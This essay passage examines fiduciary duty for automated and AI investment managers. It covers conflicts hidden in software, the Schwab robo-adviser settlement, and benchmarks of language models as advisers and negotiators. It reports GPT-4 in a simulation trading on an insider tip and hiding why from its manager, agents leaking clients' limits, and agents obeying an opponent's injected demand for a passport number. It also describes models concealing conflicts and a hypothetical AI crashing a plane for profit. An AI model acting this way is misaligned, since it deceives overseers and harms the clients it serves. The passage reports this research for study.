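If loyalty depends on reasons, an automated manager is an odd case. It is unfair to compare its good results to the lucky dart on the grounds that software has no reasons at all. The dart would have landed in the same place whatever the beneficiary needed, whereas an allocator with a well-chosen objective would pick a different portfolio if Millbrook's pension payments changed. But its choices follow Ruth's interests only as far as its objective does, and it is doubtful that her interests matter to it for their own sake.

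Trustees don't need to settle that question, because the people and firms behind the system owe the duty. They only need to know which facts the system's output depends on. They can test this by running the same decision twice, changing only whether the manager's firm would profit from it. This test is impossible with a human manager, who can't forget who pays the bonus and decide again. If the system's recommendation changes, the firm's interest influenced it.

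The no-conflict rule should not be looser for automated managers, even though it rests on the impossibility of knowing whether a conflict mattered and software can be tested by changing an input to see whether its decision changes. This test detects an influence only if it enters as information the software receives while deciding. A designer who had a conflict of interest when building the software may have left no such input to change.

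Trustees who want to rely completely on a system face a further difficulty, because a fiduciary generally may not promise in advance how to use a discretion. Lionel Smith explains that a fiduciary who did so would no longer be judging what is best for the beneficiary as each decision arises. Millbrook's board may delegate, but it should not agree to spend the next five years carrying out whatever a system recommends.

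### How a conflict gets into the software

A conflict of interest is easiest to miss in the system's objective. For example, a system might pick funds by expected return before fees. Fund A, run by the manager's sister company, is expected to earn 6.0% and charges 0.9%. Fund B, run by an unrelated firm, is expected to earn 5.8% and charges 0.1%. The system picks A, although investors would keep 5.1% from A and 5.7% from B. On £100 million, choosing A costs investors £600,000 a year and brings the sister company £900,000 in fees. The engineer who left fees out may only have wanted to keep the formula simple.

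The list of products an optimiser chooses from can do the same damage even when its objective is perfect. If the firm's sales department supplies a list of twelve funds, all run by the firm, the optimiser will choose one of the firm's funds even if every calculation it makes is impartial.

Conflicts of interest can also enter through default settings, which determine how much cash to hold, which broker to use, and which version of a fund to buy when nobody chooses otherwise. A manager may set a default for a commercial reason, and engineers hired later may maintain the software honestly for years without learning that reason.

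Training data is the hardest of these to inspect. Suppose human advisers once earned a 5% commission on one fund and 1% on another, and a firm trains a model to imitate their recommendations. The model will tend to favour the first fund even after the firm abolishes commissions. The firm has a conflict of interest if it still profits from that fund. Otherwise, the bias is a fault that should be addressed under the duty of care rather than treated as disloyalty.

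Language models can also acquire preferences from ordinary text. In *FINTRUST*, a set of tests of how far people can trust language models in finance, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models fill in the missing word, "buy" or "sell", in a sentence recommending what to do with a named company's shares. The models had no other information. Their preferences differed between industries by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for DeepSeek-V3, the lowest figure, and 1.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, the highest. The researchers used a cruder measure for models whose internal probabilities were unavailable, so part of that range may come from the measurement. Still, an automated manager with large holdings in a favoured industry would have an unintended conflict of interest that it might not detect.

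### Charles Schwab and the cash nobody explained

The best-documented conflict of interest in an automated adviser concerned how much of each client's money stayed in cash. The American brokerage Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) covers the firm's statements to clients from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab's disclosures attributed the cash holdings to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" that sought optimal returns, but its own analyses showed that in most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk.

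The cash went to Schwab's affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. For example, a client might have $50,000 in the service, with 10% of it in cash. If the bank pays 0.2% on that $5,000 and earns 2.5%, it keeps $115 a year. If the client could have earned the same 2.5% in short-term government bonds, they have in effect paid $115, or 0.23% of the whole account, for a service with no visible fee.

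Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. They gave up about $52 million in profit and interest and paid a $135 million penalty. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022) gives the more exact figure of $186.5 million, all of it for affected investors. Gurbir Grewal, who ran the SEC's enforcement division, said the firm had credited the cash level to sophisticated algorithms when "it was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

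A review of the code would probably not have exposed Schwab's conflict of interest, because the conflict lay in a commercial decision about how much cash to hold. Schwab's program could work exactly as intended, whereas AXA Rosenberg's failed to do what its designers intended. Running a decision twice, once with the bank owner's name hidden, would not have exposed the conflict either, because the software did not need to know who owned the bank. Somebody had to ask whether Schwab would have set the same cash level if it had earned nothing from the cash. Schwab's internal analyses and the bank's accounts helped to answer that question.

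Charles Schwab defended the product, arguing that cash belongs in any sound strategy and that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the firm hold part of their money in cash. This argument has some merit, since a free service has to earn money somehow and 0.23% is not an outrageous price. But clients could not compare that price with a rival's fee while Schwab was telling them that there were no hidden fees. The SEC's case was about what the firm failed to disclose, and Schwab kept the arrangement. It now warns in its documents that cash lowers returns in some markets and explains how it earns money from the cash, and clients consent to this when they enrol.

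That may be good enough for a client who can move the account elsewhere. If Millbrook's manager proposed the same arrangement, Ruth's trustees would need the bank's figures to decide whether members would save more in fees than they lost in interest.

### Disclose the conflict or remove it

In July 2023 the SEC proposed *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers*. The rule would have required firms to examine the technology they used with investors and identify any that took the firm's own interest into account. Where this put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise that effect, not just disclose it.

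The argument for the SEC's proposal was that software can tailor its recommendations to each of a million clients, and a general warning does not help any of them recognise which recommendations the firm's interest has distorted. Critics objected that the proposal covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that guides investment decisions, which could include a spreadsheet, and that firms might drop useful tools to avoid the paperwork. The criticism of the definition was fair, but a narrower definition would have addressed it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

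American investment advisers therefore remain under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Act requires an adviser to eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, covers brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors. The rules for company pension plans are stricter. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 forbids a fiduciary to deal with a plan's assets for personal benefit unless an exemption applies. In Britain, Ruth's trustees are subject to the two rules of trust law.

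None of these laws exempts a conflict because software produced it. The withdrawal removed an explicit duty to look for such conflicts. A firm cannot disclose a bias it has never noticed. Under the present rules, a regulator who finds one would have to argue that a careful and loyal adviser would have tested for it.

### Tests of language models

Early experiments placed models in simulated financial roles where misconduct could help the firm. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated firm under pressure, often traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), economists at the Bank of Italy cast models as the chief executive of a financial company and found that they differed widely in how readily they used customers' money to repay the company's debts.

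Hu and colleagues tested a conflict closer to those advisers face every day. They paired companies whose shares later rose (A) with companies whose shares fell (B), and gave eleven models several months of prices and social media posts about each. The model had to recommend one company from each pair. The researchers varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a firm gives a model before a client arrives. The prompt linked the model to A or B, and either mentioned or omitted transparency. The paper describes this link as ownership, but the prompt in its printed example states that company B developed the model. This is more like an adviser recommending an employer's shares than a firm selling off its own holdings.

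When the link moved from A to B, most models shifted towards B, although the evidence about the companies was the same. Whether A was the better choice doesn't matter much, since share prices are hard to predict and the client gets no benefit from the adviser's employer being B. The size of the shift matters more, and the detailed results suggest that the models still chose A in most cases, so the link changed only a minority of recommendations.

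The models rarely disclosed the link. Among models that reason briefly before answering, the share of responses that mentioned it ranged from 0.46% for Fin-R1 to 7.19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among those with long reasoning, it ranged from 3.33% to 14.10%. Another language model counted the mentions, and the task was to choose between two companies, which left little occasion to add anything else. A human adviser with the same link would still have had to disclose it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models treated the link as confidential.

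Telling the models to be transparent made their choices worse. They chose A even less often when the link was to B. Nobody has established why, but the instruction may draw the model's attention to the company that employs it. The finding is discouraging for a manager who plans to deal with conflicts by adding a sentence to the prompt, whatever the cause.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that bargain on someone's behalf over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The benchmark draws five duties from American agency law: loyalty, keeping within one's authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 1,435 scenarios each. A program played the other side by fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent. Each agent had a limit it must not go beyond, and sometimes had to ask permission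 before agreeing to an offer.

The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu reports candour and diligence separately. The breach rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. A simple rule-based agent, written with some inside knowledge of how the scenarios worked, got the right outcome without a breach in 92% of scenarios, compared with 6% to 75% for the language models.

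The 48% is not a rate of betrayal. None of the agents had anything to gain from the other side. A loyalty breach here means accepting terms worse than the client's limit, which 15 of the 17 models did in 6% of scenarios or fewer. Most models revealed the limit to the other side far more often, one of them in 80% of scenarios. A human negotiator who did this would usually be careless rather than disloyal, a distinction Lionel Smith is right to draw.

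Revealing the lowest price a seller would accept can still be expensive. Suppose Millbrook is selling an office building, would accept £30 million, and could get at most £34 million. The rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, which would mean a price of £32.8 million. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero, which would mean a price of £30 million. The £2.8 million loss is a worst case, because the simulated opponent exploits the disclosure perfectly, and Liu notes that today's language models often fail to.

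Agents came closest to a true failure of loyalty in scenarios where the opponent's message contained an instruction for them, such as a demand for the client's passport number disguised as a compliance check. Depending on the model, they complied in 5% to 57% of cases. An agent that follows the opponent's instructions is no longer working only for its client, even if nobody has bribed it. A fund's agents could face the same problem, because they would read documents from companies, brokers and sellers who all want the fund's money.

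Liu also tested remedies on one model. Giving the model a checklist of fiduciary duties had no significant effect. A guard written in ordinary code checked each binding step and stopped nearly all of the unauthorised agreements. It did not check messages, so it stopped none of the leaks.

Neither benchmark includes the leading commercial models of late 2026. Hu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Liu's models had at most 120 billion parameters and ran with reasoning off or low, so current systems may do considerably better. Because the researchers wrote the conflicts into the prompts, even better scores would not show how often a real fund's system faces a conflict, or how many bad trades a compliance officer would stop. The benchmarks also test separate choices, so they cannot show whether a slight bias, repeated over thousands of trades, would cost Ruth a noticeable amount.

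Millbrook's trustees could find out more by testing their own manager's system. Suppose they run it twice on 1,000 past decisions, and it buys a certain bond in 20% of them when the manager's stake in the issuer is hidden and in 26% when the stake is visible. Even if we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the six-point difference is about 1.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The trustees should also demand a list of every payment that the manager and its affiliates receive from anything the fund might hold, because no test of the software would have revealed who owned Schwab's bank.

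## What counts as a beneficiary's long-term interest

A careful and loyal manager still has to know what would be good for Ruth. Millbrook's mandate sets a target return of 3% a year above inflation, but a return matters to Ruth only for what it lets her do. She wants to stop work one day without being poor, and she may want other things from the fund that nobody has asked her about. To see where possible accounts of her interest differ, suppose her employer promised only whatever her pot grows to, and that members can move their pots between shares and cash.

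### Four candidates

The simplest view equates Ruth's interest with financial return, meaning the largest pot the fund can earn at an acceptable risk. Trustees can measure return, and money helps with almost anything she might turn out to want. But money is only a means, and advice that treats it as the end can serve her badly. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the answers of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economic theory, and nearly everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. But it also led people to spend too little of their savings in retirement. A fund could earn a nurse a good return and still serve her badly if she spent ten winters with the heating off and died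 with £300,000 in the bank.

A beneficiary's long-term interest may be whatever she wants now, as shown by her words or choices. Economists came to favour this view because they can observe choices but cannot measure what people think and feel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. But choices are hard to interpret. A beneficiary who has left her money in the default fund for ten years may like the fund, trust the trustees, or never have opened the letters. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that behaviour reveals little about what people would prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen's warning that people who have had little learn to expect little. A questionnaire that asks a low-paid nurse how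 much she needs in retirement may record her low expectations as if they were her preference.

Informed preferences are what Ruth would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In one standard example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he chooses to stay without knowing what those lives are like. Similarly, most people choosing how to save for a pension have never lived on one. Later preferences, the ones Ruth will have when she draws the money, are related to informed preferences because we can use both to correct what she wants today by considering a version of her who is better placed to judge.

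On an objective account, some things are good for her whether or not she wants them. Gabriel's examples include health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships with other people. Critics call such lists elitist. Defenders reply with a case that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If that would not be the best life for her, then full information is not enough to make a preference a good guide to a person's welfare. People who think the grass-counter has chosen well are unlikely to change their minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as bedrock. (It also covers hedonism, on which only pleasure is good for a person, but a pension fund can promote pleasure only by way of money or the goods already listed.)

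### A crash, a change of values and a dirty river

Suppose Ruth is 57, with £300,000 in shares, when the market falls by 35%. Her pot drops to £195,000, and she orders the fund to move it all to cash. If shares return 5% a year above inflation over the next ten years and cash returns 1%, she can expect about £318,000 by staying and £215,000 by leaving. She should stay if her interest is judged by return, but sell if it is judged by her present preferences.

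Most philosophers reject the theory that a person's life goes well when their current desires are satisfied, and they use harsher examples than Ruth's. In one, a boy is so angry with his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that his strongest desire is to shoot himself to get back at her. He would be far better off putting the gun down. Ruth's panic looks like a milder case if she believes that the money has gone for good. But if she is selling because her hospital is closing and she will need to live on the pot next year, cash is a sensible choice. Her order to sell is the same either way, so the fund has to find out why she gave it. The fund also needs her reason if it uses an objective account of well-being, because such an account counts both a decent income and ten years without dread as good for her.

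Suppose that at 27 Ruth wants growth and does not care where it comes from. At 67, after forty years of nursing people with liver disease, she is ashamed that brewers and distillers paid for part of her pension. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that nearly everyone's values change over a lifetime, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. More information would not remove the difficulty, because the younger Ruth could be told exactly how she will feel at 67, believe it, and still not mind about the brewers. Her informed preferences at 27 therefore conflict with her later preferences, although both are corrections to her present wishes.

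Decision theorists have not settled how to choose rationally when one's preferences may change, and a third of Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* is about this question. Neither the younger Ruth, who earns the money, nor the older Ruth, who lives on it, has an obvious right to overrule the other. Trustees can avoid part of the problem by keeping choices reversible and by favouring whatever both could use, which is a strong argument for money. They can also consider how much a choice would cost her. Leaving out the drinks companies might be worthwhile if it costs 1% of her final pot and there is a fair chance that she will come to care, but at 20% it would be a large bet on a guess about her character.

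The river is a harder case. The fund owns shares in a chemical company that saves money by polluting the river near Ruth's town. Suppose the shares add £500 to her pot, but the pollution costs her £2,000 in water bills and lost earnings from illness. The holding is good for her if judged by return, but an objective account of her interests shows that the company is bad for her. Selling the shares would not help her, because another investor would buy them, the river would stay dirty, and she would be £500 poorer. Her own welfare gives the trustees a reason to act only if they can change what the company does, for example by voting with other large shareholders.

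She may object to profiting from the river at all, even if selling achieves nothing. This objection is a moral commitment rather than a claim about her welfare, and whether trustees may act on it is a separate legal question. Gabriel notes that an action can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. The river also supplies drinking water to other people, and will supply it to some who are not yet born.

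None of the four candidates gets all three cases right alone, but trustees don't need a complete theory of the good life. On nearly every account, an old person should be able to afford food, heating and rent, so a fund can secure that much first. Above that level, people differ, and the best guide is what each member would want if they understood the facts. What members say they want is good evidence of this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends the same use of preferences for AI systems generally, as proxies for what people value rather than as the target itself. Investment returns matter as a means of paying for these things.

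### How the stated goal picks the portfolio

A manager, human or automated, needs something more definite. Suppose the fund can invest Ruth's pot in one of two ways until she retires. Portfolio A pays £400,000 for certain, while Portfolio B is equally likely to pay £250,000 or £800,000. Each goal in the table sounds like a reasonable way to look after her.

| Goal | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
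| Highest expected wealth | £400,000 | £525,000 | B |
| Best chance of at least £300,000 | 100% | 50% | A |
| Best chance of at least £500,000 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Highest value to her, relative risk aversion of 2 | £400,000 | about £381,000 | A |
| Highest value to her, relative risk aversion of 1 | £400,000 | about £447,000 | B |

The last two goals rest on the idea that an extra pound matters less to Ruth the richer she is. Economists often describe this with a formula for the value, or utility, of having wealth w:

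u(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of w when γ = 1.

γ (gamma) is her relative risk aversion. The value to her of an extra pound is proportional to 1/w^γ, where w is her wealth, so a higher γ makes that value fall faster as she gets richer. With γ = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to her when she has twice the money, and with γ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Economists call this risk aversion constant because a person with a given γ has the same attitude to gambling 10% of her wealth whether she is rich or poor.

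B is worth the same to Ruth as the certain amount whose utility equals the average utility of B's two outcomes. With γ = 2, utility is −1/w, and the average of −1/250,000 and −1/800,000 is −0.000002625. That is the utility of £380,952, so she should prefer the certain £400,000. With γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of w, and the equivalent amount is the square root of 250,000 × 800,000, or £447,214, so she should prefer B. The choice switches at a γ of about 1.68, and no questionnaire can measure a person's attitude to risk that precisely.

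Her circumstances can reverse the choice even if γ stays the same. Suppose γ is 2 and she will also have a state pension worth £200,000. She would then have £600,000 in total under A, and either £450,000 or £1,000,000 under B. B's uncertain outcome is worth about as much to her as a certain £621,000. B is now better for her because the pension makes its worse outcome less damaging.

Another defect of targets is that the size of a shortfall doesn't affect the choice. With a target of £500,000, B would still be the choice even if its bad outcome were £10,000.

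### An AI that should "serve as a fiduciary"

Legal scholar John Nay illustrates this difficulty with a thought experiment in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). A client asks an AI financial adviser to manage her retirement investments, and its designers give it the goal of maximising her expected wealth. It adopts an extremely risky strategy that nobody saw during training. The designers then change the goal to maximising the probability of "a minimum comfortable amount of wealth at retirement". The next client's wealth grows steadily on paper, but when she retires, she cannot sell the assets the system bought without driving their price down to almost nothing. Nay also describes a very capable system that bets on certain companies' shares falling, then causes a plane crash that affects those companies.

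More careful wording would prevent each of these failures, but only if somebody had anticipated them. Nay argues that nobody can state in advance how good every action would be in every situation, so any goal only approximates what the client wants, and a stronger optimiser may exploit the difference more thoroughly. The legal standard of fiduciary duty already fills such gaps in contracts, so Nay proposes adding "and serve as a fiduciary to me" to the second goal. American courts have ruled on a vast number of alleged breaches of fiduciary duty, and a language model that has learned from those rulings could apply them to new cases. Courts would also keep final authority over what the standard means, even if the AI became much more capable than any judge.

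Nay tested whether language models had learned to apply the standard by having them predict court verdicts. Nay started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke each opinion into situations, actions and the court's verdict on each action. Just over 500 opinions remained after filtering. The models being tested were given a situation and an action, and predicted whether the court had approved. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from late 2022, was right 78% of the time. Its predecessor scored 73%, and a small model from 2020 scored 27%. Always giving the same verdict would have scored about 50%.

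The 78% deserves some caution because the best-scoring model had also written the labels, which paralegals had yet to check. Models have improved a lot since, and a current one would probably do better. But even a perfect score would not show whether adding a legal standard to the client's instruction fills the gap in it or only restates it in legal terms.

The prudent trustee standard fills some of the gaps in a client's instructions. A prudent trustee considers whether the beneficiary will need cash, which rules out assets that can't be sold. Crashing a plane is a crime even if the portfolio gains from it. The standard also forbids secret payments and carelessly concentrating the fund in too few investments, even if the client never mentions them.

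A careful, loyal adviser could recommend either A or B, and no court would find a breach in the recommendation alone. Fiduciary law mostly governs how a person decides. For the result, it refers to the beneficiary's best interests, which is what the client was trying to specify. Court opinions are a poor source for defining those interests because they come from disputes over alleged wrongdoing. A model can learn a great deal from them about self-dealing banks, but very little about how a nurse with a state pension should weigh a 50% chance of £250,000.

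Nay could answer that a good fiduciary would ask her, which is the best defence of the proposal. A duty to inquire would make the system gather facts it lacks, such as her other income and what she fears most. But the system would then choose the portfolio based on her answers, and the legal standard would only require it to ask. The instruction is worth including in a mandate as long as nobody mistakes it for a statement of the goal.

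### Do models respond to the particular client?

An adviser has to use a client's answers as well as ask the right questions. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether AI models do this, using 1,000 invented clients who varied in traits including age, income, savings, debt, dependants, investment timeline and willingness to take risk. Ross and Lo made these traits almost uncorrelated so that they could separate the effect of each. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the Nano, Mini and full versions of GPT-5.4) divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

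Ross and Lo trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client's details, and measured what proportion of the prediction each detail accounted for. They squared these proportions and added them to get a concentration score, which would be 0.10 if ten details mattered equally and 1 if a single detail decided everything. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the score was 0.78. The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the prediction, and the simpler model explained 88% of the variation in what GPT-4o recommended. Ross and Lo call it heuristic collapse when a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. A client reading a single recommendation would not notice this, because the accompanying explanation can mention her children and her debts even if they barely affected the numbers.

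The newer models did better. Risk tolerance accounted for 69% of the prediction for shares with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with Mini, and the client's liquid assets mattered most in GPT-5.4's decisions about cash. Making the models search the web more than halved the concentration in GPT-4o's decisions about cash, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. Without search, at least 89% of each model's allocations were multiples of five, which suggests that they were only roughly tailored to each client.

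The robo-adviser's formula uses nothing about the client except dislike of risk, so by this measure a textbook portfolio is completely collapsed. Ross and Lo still consider it a fault for advice to depend mostly on risk tolerance, because suitability includes both willingness to take risk and capacity to bear it, and the models' advice depended almost entirely on willingness. The state pension example supports them, since the pension changed the right portfolio for a woman whose attitude to risk had not changed. The formula is acceptable only if somebody has already adjusted the risk-aversion figure for the client's circumstances.

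Using more of a client's details does not always improve the advice. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, GPT-5.2 recommended more shares to the men. This gender label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. A measure of how many inputs affect the advice would count the label's effect as a gain in personalisation.

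In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models from five companies, this time using data from real people. An American survey had asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, offering four answers, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave the models the details of 800 households, changing only the answer about risk. Among households that had changed their answer, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking the same question twice moved it by about four points at most. When 100 other clients rated their willingness to take risk at zero out of ten, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age or wealth. At the high end of the scale, the models recommended an average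 of 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those over 60.

The study also tested an instruction much like Nay's, which told the models that they must act in the client's best interest. It changed the average swing in advice by less than two points for every model. A prompt used by Choukhmane and colleagues that mentioned the user's best interest worked better, smoothing people's spending over their lives. But it also supplied fuller financial details and referred to life-cycle planning, so the phrase may not have contributed to the improvement. Liu found that a checklist of duties had no significant effect on a bargaining agent. Together, these results suggest that naming the duty has little effect by itself.

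Human advisers do not set a high standard for fitting portfolios to clients. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households in which advisers' own tastes explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or investment horizon did. Such advisers give every client a portfolio like the adviser's own, whereas the models in these studies rely heavily on one answer that the client might change next year. Millbrook's trustees can test whether their manager's system responds to members' circumstances by telling it that members will retire five years earlier than planned. If the proposed portfolio stays the same, the system is not applying the mandate.

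### The objection from paternalism

A fund that serves what Ruth would want, or what is good for her, instead of what she asks for can override her choices for her own good. People have reason to resent this paternalism even when the paternalist is right. The concern is greater with an AI system, because it might predict her regrets better than she can and apply the same correction to a million savers at once.

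Bakshi and colleagues tried to make AI recommendations more stable by telling the models, correctly, that people's answers about risk are unreliable. The average stock allocation recommended to clients who had said they would take no financial risk then rose from 4% to 22%. That helps a client who ticked the wrong box but ignores the wishes of one who really can't stand losing money, and the model has no way of telling the two apart.

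A defender of the objective account can reply that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold demanding views about the good life and still oppose all interference with other people's choices. Autonomy can also be on the list of goods, so that overriding Ruth's choice harms her in one way even if it makes her richer. These replies answer the charge that the theory is paternalistic, but they help less with trustees, who hold her money and have to do something with it.

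A pooled fund can't leave everything to Ruth, because somebody has to pick the default for members who make no choice, and refusing to think about what is good for them would only make that default worse. The objection is much stronger against a fund that takes away a choice its rules give her, or that follows only part of her instruction without telling her. A system that quietly kept a fifth of her pot in shares after she had asked for cash would be doing both.

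Asking a client about her choice is usually better than overriding it. In a further test, Bakshi and colleagues had the models ask a follow-up question when a client's answer differed from her previous one. The warning about unreliable answers had roughly halved the models' response to both mistakes and real changes of mind. When the models asked, the swing caused by a mistaken answer fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the response to a change the client confirmed stayed as strong as before or became stronger. The researchers scripted the replies to be perfectly clear, and real clients' replies will not always be. Still, Millbrook could do the same when Ruth tries to sell in a crash. It could show her the £318,000 and the £215,000, ask whether something has changed at work, give her two days to reconsider, and then do as she says.

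Capacity for risk, unlike taste for risk, is a matter of fact. If a member wants to put next year's rent into a single share, the fund can check whether she has other savings without insulting her. Refusing her would be paternalistic if she has shown that she has other savings, but may still be justified if she has shown that she has none.

### Changing what the client wants

A manager can also satisfy preferences by altering them. Suppose an app is scored on the chance that its members reach the retirement pot they say they want. Ruth says she wants £500,000, but portfolio A gives her no chance of reaching it. For two years the app shows her stories about people living happily on very little, and she lowers her target to £300,000. Her chance of success is now 100%, though portfolio A has earned her no extra money.

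This can happen without the app's designers intending it. Lange cites research showing that systems built to keep users engaged have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Pensions are especially exposed to this problem because their true results arrive so late. *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) lists reasons why investing is hard for systems that adapt to their users, including that outcomes are uncertain and delayed and that mistakes are costly. A firm that can't wait forty years to learn whether it served Ruth well will be tempted to measure her current satisfaction instead.

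The philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a drug shows why satisfying a preference is not always a benefit. The drug gives no pleasure, but it causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, and the supply is free and endless. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day and is no better off. A theory can avoid counting this as a benefit by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Counting only informed preferences offers less protection than it seems to, because Ruth may get her information from the app.

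An adviser cannot avoid influencing what a client wants. If the app teaches Ruth that markets often fall and she stops wanting to sell in a crash, it has changed her preferences to her benefit. Whether such influence is acceptable depends on why the app showed her one thing and not another. One test is whether it would have told her the same thing if the lesson had lowered its own score. Another is whether she would still accept her new target if she knew how she had come by it. A member who learns that the app raised its score by persuading her to lower her target from £500,000 will probably want her old target back.

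Trustees can remove most of the incentive to manipulate members' retirement targets by keeping those targets out of the system's control. Somebody other than the manager can record what members hope to retire on before the system starts advising them, and judge its results against those figures. Members do change their minds for good reasons, so the figures have to be open to revision, but the trustees should ask the questions that confirm a change. The part of the target that covers basic needs is the hardest to manipulate, because it depends on prices the system can't influence, such as the price of heating.

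## Fairness between present and future beneficiaries

Even if Ruth's trustees knew exactly what was good for her, they would still have to decide how much of it to give her, because she shares the Millbrook Fund with people who want other things. An 85-year-old pensioner wants income and may not live to see the market recover from a crash. Ruth, at 27, wants growth. A nurse who joins in 2060 needs the fund to still have money. If each member has a separate pot, the fund can invest each one to suit its owner's age, and most of the conflict disappears. The conflict remains when people share assets, as in a fund that promises set pensions, an endowment or a sovereign wealth fund. Norway's fund, for example, has to consider the citizens of 2100, most of whom have not been born and so cannot speak for themselves.

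### What impartiality leaves open

Trust law imposes a duty of impartiality, which requires trustees to treat beneficiaries with differing interests fairly. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Two or more beneficiaries*, which uses the wording of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, requires trustees to invest impartially, "taking into account any differing interests of the beneficiaries". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Impartiality* extends the duty to paying money out. The official comment in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Impartiality* derives the duty from loyalty, since a trustee who serves several people must be loyal to all of them.

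In a typical case, from CALI's textbook chapter *Duty of Impartiality*, a will leaves money in trust for a daughter during her life and then for her children. Suppose the trust holds £1 million and inflation is 3%. Bonds would pay the daughter £50,000 a year but never grow, so after 25 years her children would inherit £478,000 in today's money. Shares with a 2% dividend and a price that rises 5% a year would pay her only £20,000 at first but leave her children about £1.6 million in today's money.

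A trustee who bought only bonds because the daughter telephoned every week would break the duty. Between the extremes, the duty gives little guidance, and the Colorado comment notes that the Act has no rules for dividing receipts and expenses between the two sides. Stimmel Law, a law firm, lists several methods that states offer, including unitrust statutes, which let a trustee pay out a fixed percentage of the trust's whole value. Someone still has to choose that percentage. At 4%, the daughter would get £40,000 from the shares in the first year, her payments would then rise roughly with inflation, and the grandchildren would inherit about what the trust is worth now.

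English courts leave trustees similar freedom. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the trustees of a pension scheme had used a surplus to benefit working members and given pensioners nothing. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, holding that trustees may prefer some beneficiaries to others if they use the power for its proper purpose and consider everything relevant. Millbrook's board therefore has to consider the nurse of 2060, but no court will tell it how to weigh a pound for her against a pound for today's pensioner.

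### Guardians of the future

In *What is permanent endowment income?* (1974), the economist James Tobin calls the trustees of a university endowment "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". In his account, they assume that their university will last for ever, so they spend only what the fund can sustain for ever and do not count on future gifts. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, points out that Tobin may have been describing how trustees think rather than endorsing it.

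Suppose a fund of 100 earns 3% a year above inflation and spends at the start of each year. If it spends 3%, its real value changes by a factor of 0.97 × 1.03 = 0.9991 each year, and after 50 years it holds about 96. It shrinks slightly because money paid out in January earns nothing for the rest of the year, and spending 2.91% would keep it at 100. If it spends 4%, the yearly factor is 0.9888, and after 50 years it holds about 57. Beneficiaries get more under the 4% rule for the first 28 years and less every year after that. Norway's government faced this choice in 2017, when it expected lower returns and cut its guideline for drawing on the national fund from 4% to 3%.

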